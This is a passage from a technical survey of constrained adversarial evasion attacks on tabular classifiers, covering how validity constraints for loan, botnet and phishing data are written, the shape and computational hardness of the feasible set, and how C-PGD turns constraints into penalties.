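Simonetto and colleagues used a more elaborate rule as a defence. They added an extra binary feature e to the data, equal to 1 when exactly one of two chosen features is at or above its training average. An attacker who pushes one of the two across its average then has to change e as well. They wrote the rule as an equation between e and an exclusive "or" of two comparisons. Strictly, this is not a formula of the grammar, because a comparison is true or false and not a number that e could equal. With averages m_1 and m_2, a version that follows the grammar needs four cases:

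(e = 1 ∧ f_1 ≥ m_1 ∧ f_2 < m_2) ∨ (e = 1 ∧ f_1 < m_1 ∧ f_2 ≥ m_2) ∨ (e = 0 ∧ f_1 ≥ m_1 ∧ f_2 ≥ m_2) ∨ (e = 0 ∧ f_1 < m_1 ∧ f_2 < m_2).

### Exponents, rounding and other limits

The instalment formula contains (1+R)^T, and the grammar has no exponents. If the loan term T were fixed, the power could be written as repeated multiplication, but T is a feature that can change during the attack. No single formula in the grammar can define (1+R)^T for every T, because any quantity such a formula defines grows no faster than some power of T, and (1+R)^T eventually outgrows every power of T. So the instalment relation, which Simonetto and colleagues list as one of their LCLD constraints, cannot be written in their grammar.

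The solution is to write one case per term:

(T = 36 ∧ I = L·R(1+R)^36 / ((1+R)^36 − 1)) ∨ (T = 60 ∧ I = L·R(1+R)^60 / ((1+R)^60 − 1)).

An attacker who changes the loan term from 36 to 60 months switches to the second case and has to lower the instalment from 332.14 to 222.44. Two cases are manageable, but the constraint for a mortgage lender that allows any whole number of months from 12 to 360 would need 349 cases.

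Division causes a smaller problem, because the formula becomes 0/0 for an interest-free loan (R = 0). Multiplying both sides by the denominator removes the division, but at R = 0 the equation becomes 0 = 0, which any instalment satisfies. The original discounting equation avoids both problems, and for a 36-month loan with R = 0 it correctly gives L = 36·I.

The equality also needs room for rounding to the cent, which changes an instalment by at most half a cent (on the example loan, from 332.1431 to 332.14). Writing F for the right-hand side of the instalment formula, the constraint becomes

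I − F ≤ 0.005 ∧ F − I ≤ 0.005.

A tolerance of half a cent is enough only if the instalment is the only rounded value. If the file also stores the annual rate to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, that rounding can shift F by about 2.4 cents on this loan, and by four times as much on a loan of 40,000. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore has to consider every rounded value and the range of loan sizes in the file.

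Nishad and colleagues need a much looser tolerance, because they estimate linear relations from the sensor readings of water plants, and even normal readings fit these relations only approximately. They accept a changed record if a weighted sum of its features is at most one standard deviation above the average for normal training records. If the sums follow a bell curve, about 16% of normal records would count as invalid. The condition as written also has no lower limit, so a record whose sum is far too low would pass.

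The grammar cannot express rules that depend on information outside the feature vector. In the URL data, for example, one feature is a page's rank in an outside service. No formula can compute that rank from the address, so the practical choice is to make the feature immutable. The grammar also cannot express rules that relate several records, because it has names for the features of one record and their original values, but not for the features of another record. For example, a bank may require that two applications from the same person on the same day state the same income, or that one borrower's loans together stay under a limit.

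### What can exist and what this attacker can change

When Ω contains x_i, whether x + δ ⊨ Ω holds depends on both the original record and the modified one, although the notation appears to describe only a single record. Suppose an attack raises the monthly rate on the example loan to 0.011 and recomputes the instalment correctly. A lender could well have issued that loan, but the record violates R = x_2 because the borrower's original rate was 0.01. The same record would have passed if the attack had started from a loan with a rate of 0.011.

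Formulas that include x_i describe what the attacker can do, while formulas without it describe what can exist. For example, the rule that connections in botnet traffic may only increase, f ≥ x_i, applies because this attacker cannot produce traffic with fewer connections, even though such traffic exists. The 1,500-byte limit on packets comes from the network and applies to every sender.

Mixing the two kinds of constraint makes results harder to interpret, because a single count of invalid outputs combines two different failures. If an attack's output breaks the instalment formula, no such loan exists. If it breaks only R = x_2, the loan could exist, but this borrower could not bring it about. An accomplice inside the lender could, so under that threat model R = x_2 would no longer apply, but the instalment formula still would.

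Whether a formula contains x_i also affects whether a deployed system can check it. A bank that receives an application does not see the attacker's original record, so it can test only the formulas without x_i. The assumption that the system rejects records outside Ω is literally true only for those formulas. The other constraints hold because the attacker has no access to the features involved, for example when the credit bureau supplies them directly.

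With x_i, the grammar can even express the size limit. For two features, the L_2 ball is the formula

(f_1 − x_1)·(f_1 − x_1) + (f_2 − x_2)·(f_2 − x_2) ≤ ε·ε.

The definition of the feasible set thus separates the ball from Ω only by convention. The convention is useful because the ball is simple for optimisers to handle, and the other constraints are harder.

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) separates domain constraints, which describe which records can exist, from adversarial constraints, which describe what the attacker must preserve. A denial-of-service attack floods a target with traffic, so a low packet rate would defeat its purpose. The paper therefore requires every feature to stay within the range observed for the attack's own class, which for the packet rate is roughly 0.75 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This also offers some protection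 against changes that alter the correct label, such as the loan applicant becoming unemployed. The 2021 grammar can express such ranges as boundaries, but it has no symbol for the label y, so each class would need its own Ω.

### Inequalities, Boolean clauses and denial constraints

Other attack papers use different notations, and the choice affects which rules an attack can respect. The table compares them on four rules.

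| Rule | Grammar of 2021 | Differentiable inequalities | Boolean clauses | Denial constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment formula, any term | one case per term | directly | roughly, with bins | roughly, in steps |
| Term is 36 or 60 | directly | as a polynomial | directly | with constants |
| If a > 0 then b > 0 | directly | with an extra function | directly | with constants |
| Two new records must agree | no | no | no | directly |

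Nishad and colleagues write constraints as inequalities g(x) ≤ b, where g can be any differentiable function. Exponents are allowed, so the instalment formula can be written without splitting it into cases, as two inequalities that together make an equality. Restricting T to either 36 or 60 is less direct, but (T − 36)²·(T − 60)² ≤ 0 does so because a product of squares is never negative. For counts, the rule "if a > 0 then b > 0" becomes min(a, 1 − b) ≤ 0, but the minimum has no derivative where its two arguments are equal. Nishad and colleagues nonetheless include max{x_i, x_j}, which has the same problem, among their examples.

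In principle, differentiability excludes very little, because for any set that includes its own boundary, some smooth function is zero on the set and positive everywhere else. In practice, the gradient of g also needs to lead towards valid records, and the gradient of the term polynomial does not do so everywhere. It is zero at T = 48, halfway between the two valid terms.

Sheatsley and colleagues use Boolean clauses. Each clause is an "or" of conditions of the form "this feature lies in this set", and a valid record satisfies all the clauses, a layout that logicians call conjunctive normal form. Their example has a protocol, TCP or UDP, and a service, SSH, DNS or NTP. SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over either. Two clauses capture this:

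(protocol ∈ {TCP} ∨ service ∈ {DNS, NTP}) ∧ (protocol ∈ {UDP} ∨ service ∈ {SSH, DNS}).

The clause on the left requires a UDP flow to use DNS or NTP, and the one on the right requires a TCP flow to use SSH or DNS. Both can also be written in the 2021 grammar. But clauses contain no arithmetic, and they treat a continuous feature as a set of bins. Suppose one bin holds amounts from 10,000 to 11,000 and another holds instalments from 330 to 350. A loan of 10,000 with instalments of 332.14 and a loan of 10,500 with instalments of 348.75 are both valid. A loan of 10,500 with instalments of 332.14 is impossible, but it falls in the same bins, so clauses that accept the valid loans also accept it. Narrower bins reduce this error but greatly increase the number of possible clauses.

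The size of the sets also matters. To model the least constrained attacker, Sheatsley and colleagues allow only one value in each set. In the protocol example this leaves six possible clauses, each of which forbids some real combination. For instance, "TCP or DNS" forbids NTP over UDP. All six are therefore rejected, so SSH over UDP would count as valid.

Denial constraints come from database research. Each one lists conditions that no pair of records may satisfy together:

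for all records x and x′, not (p_1 ∧ p_2 ∧ … ∧ p_m).

Ben-Tov and colleagues define each condition p as a comparison between a feature of x and a feature of x′, using the same six comparisons as the 2021 grammar. The rule about two applications from one person becomes ¬(same person ∧ same day ∧ different income).

An attack changes one record at a time, so Ben-Tov and colleagues take x′ from the training data. The features of x′ are then known numbers, and moving the "not" inwards turns the constraint into an "or" of comparisons between features and constants. Each denial constraint becomes one formula per training record, about 8,700 for their phishing data. To limit the number of formulas, they keep only the highest-ranked constraints and a few training records for each. This approach loses most of the added expressiveness of denial constraints, because the attack never compares two changed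 records with each other.

Denial constraints cannot express arithmetic either. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which is impossible. If no link can be both, the 2021 grammar expresses the rule with the single inequality empty + external ≤ 1. A denial constraint can only forbid pages beyond one pair of thresholds, such as "at least 80% empty and more than 20% external". Ruling out a page with 70% empty and 40% external links takes another constraint, and any finite number of them only approximates the inequality's sloping boundary with a staircase.

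To save computing time, Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared each feature only with the same feature in another record, for example one record's link count with another's. They argue that comparing different features is mostly meaningless because the features measure different things. That is true of age and income, but some validity rules do compare different features, such as open_accounts ≤ total_accounts and "the hostname is no longer than the address". Constraints limited to same-feature comparisons can capture such rules only indirectly, again in steps.

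### The constraints written for each dataset

Simonetto and colleagues wrote the constraints for the four recurring datasets by hand. The table gives the number of constraints for each dataset, with the descriptions from the 2021 and 2024 papers side by side.

| Dataset | Immutable features | Relations | Described in 2021 as | Described in 2024 as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 19 | 10 | 3 linear, 7 non-linear | 3 linear, 7 non-linear |
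| CTU-13 | 324 | 360 | 326 linear, 34 non-linear | all linear |
| URL | not stated | 14 | 7 linear, 7 if-then | all linear in the main text, 7 linear and 7 if-then in the appendix |
| WiDS | not stated | 30 | not used | all linear |

LCLD also has 94 boundaries, two for each of its 47 columns. The boundaries on a one-hot column require only a value between 0 and 1, so the values (0.5, 0.5, 0) across three such columns would satisfy them. The counts omit the type constraints that exclude these values.

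The papers do not explain why the 34 non-linear relations of CTU-13 became linear. One possible reason is that the same rule can be written in either form. For example, a rule that limits the average packet to 1,500 bytes can be written as bytes/packets ≤ 1,500, which is non-linear because it divides one feature by another. Multiplying both sides by the number of packets gives bytes ≤ 1,500·packets, which is linear and accepts the same traffic whenever there is at least one packet.

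The if-then rules for web addresses can also be written as linear inequalities. If a, the count of "http", never exceeds ten, then a ≤ 10·b enforces "if a > 0 then b > 0", because b = 0 forces a to be 0 and b ≥ 1 allows any a up to ten. The two versions agree on whole numbers but can differ on fractions. For example, a = 1 and b = 0.05 satisfy the if-then rule but violate the inequality. A gradient attack passes through such fractions on its way to a whole number, so the choice of version can change its result.

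The number of relations depends just as much on how someone writes them. Joining two formulas with ∧ gives one formula, so LCLD's ten relations could equally count as one, and the instalment relation alone could count as one rule, two cases or four inequalities. A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean a stricter Ω. A single equation such as the instalment formula fixes one feature once the others have values, while hundreds of upper limits may exclude nothing near the original record. Simonetto and colleagues call URL the simplest of their datasets, citing its 14 constraints and 63 features. These counts measure how much there is to write down and are only a loose guide to how hard the attack is.

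## The shape of the feasible set and why it is hard to search

The feasible set Δ_p(x) is the part of a ball around the original record that satisfies the formulas in Ω. PGD works well if this set is convex and has some volume. Many validity constraints instead leave a thin surface or several separate pieces, so an attack that moves in small steps has to pass through invalid records to get from one valid record to another.

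### Cuts that keep the set convex

Immutability constraints complicate the search least. With three features scaled from 0 to 1 and an L_2 budget of 0.5, the allowed perturbations form a solid ball of radius 0.5. Freezing one feature leaves a disc of the same radius, and freezing two leaves a line segment of length 1. On CTU-13, immutability reduces 756 dimensions to 432. The result is still a ball, in fewer dimensions, and an attack satisfies the constraint by leaving the frozen features unchanged.

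A bound on a feature's value cuts the perturbation ball along a flat face. If the feature is already at its minimum, the face passes through the centre and removes half the ball. The rule that a botnet's connections may only increase, f ≥ x_i, has the same effect. With ten such features, only 1/1,024 of the ball remains, because all ten must increase, and that is one of 2^10 equally large combinations of increases and decreases.

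Attacks on images must respect boundaries too. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) studies L_1 attacks with ε = 12 on photographs whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In the L_1 ball alone, the step that raises the loss fastest spends the whole budget on one value, but no pixel value can change by more than 1. When the step must also respect the pixel limits, the best one for a randomly placed image changes at least 18.5 values on average. Earlier attacks handled these limits with a shortcut that put parts of the allowed set out of reach, so some published results overestimated how robust the models were.

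A linear relation between two features cuts the region an attack can search at an angle. Suppose a borrower has 8 open accounts out of 10 in total, and the attack may move this point anywhere within a disc of radius 5 accounts (ignoring that accounts come in whole numbers). The rule open_accounts ≤ total_accounts removes everything beyond a diagonal line about 1.4 accounts from the centre, leaving about 68% of the disc.

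Linear inequalities keep the feasible set convex, because if two records satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point on the line between them. This makes a linear classifier easy to attack. Its score rises steadily in one direction, so a search that keeps increasing the score within the convex set cannot get stuck below the maximum, and standard solvers find the maximum quickly even with hundreds of inequalities. Against a neural network, the search can still get stuck, because the loss has many local maxima.

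### Equalities leave no volume

If three features must add up to 1, the feasible set shrinks from a solid ball to a flat disc. The disc is convex, but it has no volume, so a point drawn at random from the ball satisfies the equation with probability zero. Each further independent equation removes another dimension.

Rounding instalments to the cent gives the surface a little thickness. At 1% a month over 36 months, the correct instalment is 315.54 dollars for a loan of 9,500 dollars and 348.75 for one of 10,500. If an attacker draws an amount and an instalment at random from these two ranges, the valid instalments for any given amount fill a window one cent wide in a range of 33.21 dollars, so about one draw in 3,300 is a valid loan. With a second, equally tight equation on another feature, the chance falls to about one in 11 million. A gradient step that ignores the formula is little more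 likely to land in the window than a random draw. This alone could explain why plain PGD produced no valid loans in the 2021 experiments.

Freezing features can simplify an equation. With the rate and the term fixed, the correct instalment is 0.0332 times the amount, so the valid loans lie on a straight line. A constraint that a dataset's documentation lists as non-linear may therefore be linear for an attacker who can change only some of the features in it.

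### Curves, corners and separate pieces

A feature that is the ratio of two others usually makes the surface of valid records curved. Suppose a credit file stores the number of open accounts, the total number of accounts and the share that are open. The records (2, 4, 0.5) and (8, 10, 0.8) are both valid. The point halfway between them is (5, 7, 0.65), but 5 divided by 7 is about 0.71, so that record is impossible and the set is not convex.

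An inequality on a product of features can also make the feasible set non-convex, though not always. For positive features, f_1·f_2 ≤ 4 allows (1, 4) and (4, 1) but not their midpoint (2.5, 2.5), where the product is 6.25. The opposite inequality, f_1·f_2 ≥ 4, gives a convex region.

A disjunction joins two regions, and the result often has an inward corner. For example, two non-negative counts might have to satisfy the rule "if a ≥ 1 then b ≥ 1". If an attack can pass through fractional values, the valid region is an L shape containing the points where a < 1 or b ≥ 1. The points (0, 0) and (2, 1) are valid, but their midpoint (1, 0.5) is not, so the region is not convex. The rule "if a > 0 then b > 0" is equivalent for whole numbers, but with fractions it excludes only the points where b = 0 and a > 0, and the set stays convex. However, an invalid point such as (1, 0) then has no nearest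 valid point, because b can be any positive number, however small.

Requiring counts to be whole numbers breaks the feasible set into isolated points. Around a record with two counts, a disc of radius 1.5 contains only nine valid points (the record itself and its eight neighbours). If each of 20 counts can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

The loan example combines several of these effects. Suppose the borrower can choose the amount and the term, and the lender fixes the rate at 1% a month. In a three-dimensional plot of amount, term and instalment, the valid loans form two separate line segments:

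- at T = 36, the instalment is 0.0332 times the amount;
- at T = 60, it is 0.0222 times the amount.

The midpoint between the two valid loans of 10,000 is a loan over 48 months with an instalment of 277.29. The lender doesn't offer that term, and even if it did, the correct instalment would be 263.34. An attack can reach the other segment only by jumping directly to it or by passing through invalid records.

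The budget ε determines whether an attack can reach the other segment. If the two terms are scaled to 0 and 1, the segment at T = 60 lies entirely outside the ball for any ε below 1, whatever the norm, and the feasible set is a single straight segment.

### Norms and costs for mixed features

The same problem is worse for categorical features. With plain 0/1 codes, changing a loan's purpose from "car" to "home" turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The L_2 norm of this change is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41, which exceeds a budget of 0.5. A change to a single yes-or-no feature has a norm of 1, which is also over the budget.

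Simonetto and colleagues used this budget of 0.5 on all four recurring datasets in 2024. They chose L_2 as "suitable for both numerical and categorical features", but they do not state how they scale the one-hot columns. If the columns keep their plain 0/1 codes, no attack can change a category, and the reported robust accuracy covers only changes to numerical features. An evaluator can avoid this by multiplying the columns of each one-hot group by a factor when measuring distance. A factor of 1/√2 gives a switch between categories a distance of 1, and a switch fits within 0.5 only if the factor is about 0.35 or less. The attackers in two papers that both report ε = 0.5 may therefore have quite different capabilities.

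The L_2 norm also shares one budget among all the features. A budget of 0.5 lets a single feature move by half its range, or 25 features each move by a tenth of their range. If all 432 mutable features of CTU-13 move equally, each can move by only 2.4% of its range. Under the L_∞ norm, every feature can move by the full budget, however many others change.

Ben-Tov and colleagues apply their cap on the largest change to a standardised L_∞ norm,

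max_i |δ_i / R_i|,

where R_i is the width of feature i's range and i runs only over ordered features, meaning continuous features and ordered whole numbers. With their cap of 1/30, a loan amount with a range of 39,000 dollars can change by up to 1,300. An ordered whole-number feature whose range is narrower than 30 cannot change at all, because a single step would exceed the cap. Categories do not enter the formula, so the cap allows a switch to any other category. An occupation could then change completely while a count from 0 to 20 stayed fixed, which seems an odd picture of an attacker's effort.

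The measure also depends on extreme values. If one person in the data has an income of 10 million, a cap of 1/30 lets every applicant overstate their income by about 333,000.

Ben-Tov and colleagues argue for L_0 because each feature of a record tends to describe a different matter, so each additional change takes a different kind of effort. L_0 does not require features to share a scale, and it treats categories and numbers alike, provided it counts a one-hot group as one feature rather than several. But it does not limit how far a feature moves, so Ben-Tov and colleagues combine it with the cap.

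An L_0 limit also makes the allowed set non-convex, even without validity constraints. In three dimensions, the perturbations that change at most one feature make up the three coordinate axes. This set contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) but not their midpoint, which changes two features. The attacker has to choose which features to change as well as how far to move them, and there are more than 13 million ways to choose three features from 432.

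The table compares four changes to a loan record whose features are scaled from 0 to 1. It treats the loan term as an ordered number.

| Change | L_2 | L_∞ | Standardised L_∞ | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, by a tenth of its range | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 25 numerical features, each by a tenth of its range | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25 |
| Term, from 36 to 60 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
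| Purpose, from car to home | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker who wants to make money probably doesn't care about these numbers. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe an approach by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso that gives each feature a price, so the budget is an amount of money. A norm assigns the same size to δ and −δ, but their prices can differ. Prices can reflect that an applicant can overstate an income by typing a number but has to pay off a recorded debt to reduce it. They also allow a comparison with the gain, since a rational fraudster wouldn't spend 800 dollars to obtain 500. However, someone who knows the domain has to set the prices by hand for every new dataset.

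*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) measures distance by multiplying each squared change by the feature's absolute SHAP value, an estimate of how much that feature contributed to the model's prediction. This puts numbers and categories on one scale and gives more weight to changes in influential features. But a feature's influence on the model doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to change. A feature with a SHAP value of zero can change by any amount without adding to the distance, and since the weights differ between models, equal distances on two models don't represent equal attacks.

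Simonetto and colleagues note that none of the proposed measures of how noticeable a change is had been tested on people or compared with the others. They kept L_2 because it was the most established.

### A larger set can only help the attacker

If an evaluator raises the budget from ε to ε′ or drops formulas from Ω, every perturbation that was allowed before is still allowed, so the old feasible set lies inside the new one. Exact robust accuracy counts a record as safe only if no allowed perturbation succeeds, so neither change can increase it as long as the classifier, test records and norm stay the same. The feasible sets are also nested across norms, because for the same ε the L_1 ball lies inside the L_2 ball, which lies inside the L_∞ ball.

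Measured robust accuracy can break this rule because real attacks miss solutions, and the size of the violation gives a lower bound on how many they missed. In the 2021 loan experiments, MoEvA2 found valid attacks for 97.48% of the loans. Plain PGD ignored the constraints, so it could have found all of the same attacks, but it changed the label of only 22.2% of the loans. It therefore missed attacks on at least 75% of the loans.

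Simonetto and colleagues' 2024 results contain similar violations. They tested budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 5 with CAA, an attack that runs CAPGD first and then uses evolutionary search on the records where CAPGD fails. Between ε = 1 and ε = 5, the measured robust accuracy rose for five of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. The largest rise was for STG, a loan model, from 38.5% to 48.9%. At ε = 5, the attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 10.4% of the loans. One possible cause is that CAPGD starts with steps of length 2ε and takes only ten steps in total, which may be too coarse for such a large ball. A simple remedy is to count a record as broken at ε = 5 if the attack has already broken it at any smaller budget.

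Nesting can also help an attack search. Croce and Hein observe that the points with the highest loss usually lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, where a search takes many steps to find them, but in the interior of a larger ball. Their attack therefore spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the rest in the allowed ball of radius ε.

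### Why the constraints alone make the problem hard

Some search methods fail when the feasible set is a thin surface or is split into separate pieces. A better method might handle these cases, but complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any method can always do so quickly.

The argument uses Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a Boolean formula F true. F combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". Checking a proposed choice is fast, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's length, but nobody knows a fast way to find a choice that works for every formula that has one. Problems whose solutions can be checked fast form the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

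The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that satisfiability and tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent, so either all of them have fast methods or none does. Whether they do is the open question of P versus NP. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

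Any satisfiability problem can be turned into an evasion attack. Let F have the variables v_1, …, v_n. Create a record with one binary feature for each variable and one more binary feature z, which acts as a switch. Apart from the binary types, let Ω be the single formula

(z = 1 ∧ F) ∨ (z = 0 ∧ v_1 = 0 ∧ … ∧ v_n = 0).

The original record x has every feature at 0, so it is valid by the right half of the formula. The budget is ε = 1 in the L_∞ norm, which allows every combination of zeros and ones. The classifier predicts class 1 if z is above one half and class 0 otherwise. The correct label of x is class 0.

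If some choice of values makes F true, then the record with those values and z = 1 is valid, lies inside the ball and gets the wrong label. Conversely, a successful attack must have z = 1, which makes the right half of Ω false, so F must be true. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when F is satisfiable. The attack problem is NP-hard because a fast attack that found an adversarial example whenever one exists would also solve satisfiability.

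For example, let F be (v_1 ∨ v_2) ∧ (¬v_1 ∨ v_3), where ¬ means "not". The values v_1 = 0, v_2 = 1, v_3 = 0 make it true, so the record (0, 1, 0) with z = 1 is a successful attack. If F also requires ¬v_2 and ¬v_3, then v_1 must be true because v_2 is false, and v_3 must be true because v_1 is true. This contradicts ¬v_3, so no attack exists, and the all-zero record is the only valid one.

The classifier here is linear, and the attacker starts from a valid record, so neither of these makes the general problem easy. Nor does restricting Ω to linear relations. A clause such as v_1 ∨ ¬v_2 ∨ v_3 can be written as

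v_1 + (1 − v_2) + v_3 ≥ z,

with v_i ≤ z for every variable. When z = 0, these inequalities force all the variables to 0, and when z = 1, they require every clause to hold. (Any formula can be rewritten as a list of such clauses, with some extra variables, without becoming much longer.) The only remaining obstacle is that the features are binary. If fractions were allowed, setting z to 1 and every v_i to one half would satisfy all clauses with two or more terms, whether or not F is satisfiable. A solver for continuous problems finds that point immediately, but it is no use to the attacker.

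The difficulty remains with continuous features if the grammar includes products. The equation v·(1 − v) = 0 holds only when v is 0 or 1, so it turns a continuous feature into a binary one.

### Why some classifiers are hard even without constraints

The classifier can also make the search hard. A tree ensemble, for example, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. F can be written as m clauses of three terms each, and each clause can be given a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, treating a feature above one half as true. The total is m exactly when F is satisfied. Suppose the ensemble predicts the wrong class when the total exceeds m − 1/2, and the attack starts from the middle of the cube with a ball that covers all of it. Finding an attack is then the same as satisfying F, even though Ω is empty. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian,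 Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proves hardness for tree ensembles.

A single decision tree is easy to search by comparison. Each leaf covers a box of feature values, so an attacker can go through the leaves that assign a wrong label and pick the nearest box. With validity constraints, the attacker must also check whether each box contains a valid record, which can again be hard.

Neural networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, can encode a formula too. For features between 0 and 1, one unit per clause computes min(1, s), where s adds v for each plain variable and 1 − v for each negated one. Another unit per variable computes a penalty, min(v, 1 − v), which is zero only at 0 and 1. The network's score is the sum of the clause values minus a large multiple of the summed penalties, so rounding a fractional feature to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the score. The score can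 then exceed m − 1/2 only if F is satisfiable. This construction needs only one hidden layer and no constraint beyond an L_∞ ball. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP.

| Classifier | Allowed set | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | plain L_∞ ball | each feature moves by ε in its better direction |
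| Linear | L_∞ ball and linear inequalities | fast, by linear programming |
| Linear | the same, with binary features | NP-hard |
| Single decision tree | plain L_∞ ball | fast, by checking each leaf |
| Tree ensemble | plain L_∞ ball | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | plain L_∞ ball | NP-hard |

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no method is both fast and correct on every combination of classifier, record and constraints. It doesn't mean that attacking a particular loan model is hard. The proofs use constraints and classifiers constructed so that finding a successful attack would solve another hard problem. They concern how running time grows with the size of that problem, whereas LCLD has a fixed set of 28 features and ten relations.

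Real constraints also tend to let an attacker choose some features freely and then compute the rest. For a loan, the attacker can choose the amount, rate and term and then calculate the instalment, as a lender does. The record in the reduction can't be built this way, because setting any variable of F requires considering the clauses that tie it to the others. Constraints like these occur in staff rosters and product configurations, for example, but none of the relations described for the loan, botnet and phishing data looks like one.

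In Simonetto and colleagues' 2024 experiments, whether the constraints were linear was a poor predictor of how hard it was to find an attack. LCLD has seven non-linear relations, yet CAPGD took about a second to reduce one loan model's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%. On CTU-13, whose relations are all linear according to the paper, CAPGD found no valid attack on any of the five models. Evolutionary search did find valid attacks on one of these models, reducing its accuracy from 96.1% to zero. The number of relations, the whole-number features and the classifier itself may all have contributed to CAPGD's failure, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

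Worst-case hardness therefore does not protect a model from attack. A bank would need attacks to be hard on its own model and for nearly all its applicants, while a fraudster needs only one application for which the search is easy. A proof that P = NP might not change much in practice either because, as Basu and Sabin point out, it would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to use.

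## Turning constraints into penalties

The test x + δ ⊨ Ω returns only "true" or "false". It returns "false" whether a loan violates a constraint by ten cents or by a thousand dollars, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. A penalty function replaces this result with a number that is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the violation. The attack can subtract this number from the loss and maximise the difference by gradient ascent.

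### The translation table

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues published a rule for turning formulas in their grammar into penalties. Below, P(ω) is the penalty of a formula ω, abs is the absolute value, and τ is a very small positive number.

| Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ω_1 ∧ ω_2 | P(ω_1) + P(ω_2) |
| ω_1 ∨ ω_2 | min(P(ω_1), P(ω_2)) |
| ψ ∈ {ψ_1, …, ψ_k} | the smallest of abs(ψ − ψ_1), …, abs(ψ − ψ_k) |
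| ψ_1 ≤ ψ_2 | max(0, ψ_1 − ψ_2) |
| ψ_1 < ψ_2 | max(0, ψ_1 − ψ_2 + τ) |
| ψ_1 = ψ_2 | abs(ψ_1 − ψ_2) |

"And" becomes a sum of penalties, which is zero only if every penalty is zero, and "or" becomes a minimum, which is zero if at least one penalty is zero. The penalty for membership is the distance to the nearest listed value, so a loan term of 40 months has a penalty of 4 when the lender offers 36 and 60. The paper omits the absolute values in this row, presumably by mistake. As printed, the 40-month term would get 40 − 60 = −20 and would wrongly pass, because any penalty of zero or less counts as satisfied.

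An inequality has a penalty of 0 when it holds. If open accounts must not exceed total accounts, a borrower with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2. A strict inequality needs τ because without it, the penalty would be 0 when the two sides are equal, even though the inequality is false. For ≥ and >, the two sides are swapped.

A program needs a specific value for τ, and the choice matters for if-then rules. Suppose a web address contains "http" three times and no slash. This breaks the rule a ≤ 0 ∨ b > 0, where a counts "http" and b counts slashes, and the penalty is min(3, τ) = τ. If τ is a millionth and the validity check tolerates errors of a thousandth, the address passes despite breaking the rule. For counts, τ = 1 avoids this, since b > 0 and b ≥ 1 mean the same for whole numbers.

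The grammar also allows ≠, but the table has no row for it. DL2, a system for training neural networks with logical rules, does have one. According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), DL2 assigns a positive constant when the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. This detects the violation but has no slope. A better row follows from the other rules, because ψ_1 ≠ ψ_2 means ψ_1 < ψ_2 ∨ ψ_1 > ψ_2. The penalty works out as

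max(0, τ − abs(ψ_1 − ψ_2)),

a small peak at equality that slopes down to zero on both sides. Only at the very top does it give no direction.

Other translations are possible. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) treats them as a family, each pairing a syntax with a function that turns its formulas into losses. DL2, for example, multiplies the penalties in an "or" instead of taking the smaller one. The product is also zero exactly when at least one half holds, but it scales the gradient of each half's penalty by the other half's penalty.

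### The penalty of an impossible loan

The loan whose amount alone rose to 10,500 has an instalment of 332.14 where the formula requires 348.75. With the constraint written as one case per term, the 36-month case has a penalty of

abs(36 − 36) + abs(332.14 − 348.75) = 16.61.

The 60-month case requires an instalment of 233.57, so its penalty is 24 + 98.57 = 122.57. The "or" takes the smaller, 16.61. (The second sum adds months to dollars, which causes trouble later.)

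The penalty depends on how the rule is written. Multiplying both sides of the instalment formula by its denominator leaves the same loans valid but lowers this loan's penalty to 7.16. The original discounting equation, which compares the amount with the present value of the payments, gives a penalty of about 500. All three versions give a penalty of zero to exactly the same loans, but their slopes differ widely, so a gradient attack can behave differently under each.

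### C-PGD and its update

Constrained PGD (C-PGD), the gradient attack of the 2021 paper, looks for the perturbation that maximises

loss(h(x + δ), y) − Σ_i P(x + δ, ω_i) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The ball stays a hard limit, while the validity constraints become costs. The update is that of PGD with two additions:

x^(t+1) = Π( R( x^t + α · sign(∇loss − Σ_i ∇P_i) ) ).

The repair function R recomputes some features from the others. C-PGD uses it for constraints whose penalties are not convex. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Penalties of linear equations and inequalities are convex, and so are their sums, but the minimum of several such penalties usually is not.

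A loan shows how the penalty is supposed to work. We scale the amount and the instalment to run from 0 to 1, assuming that instalments range from 0 to 1,500 dollars, and measure the instalment penalty on the same scale as the instalment. When the instalment is too low, the penalty rises by 0.86 for each unit of the amount and falls by 1 for each unit of the instalment. We also assume that the loss rises at slope 2 as the amount increases and at slope 0.3 as the instalment decreases.

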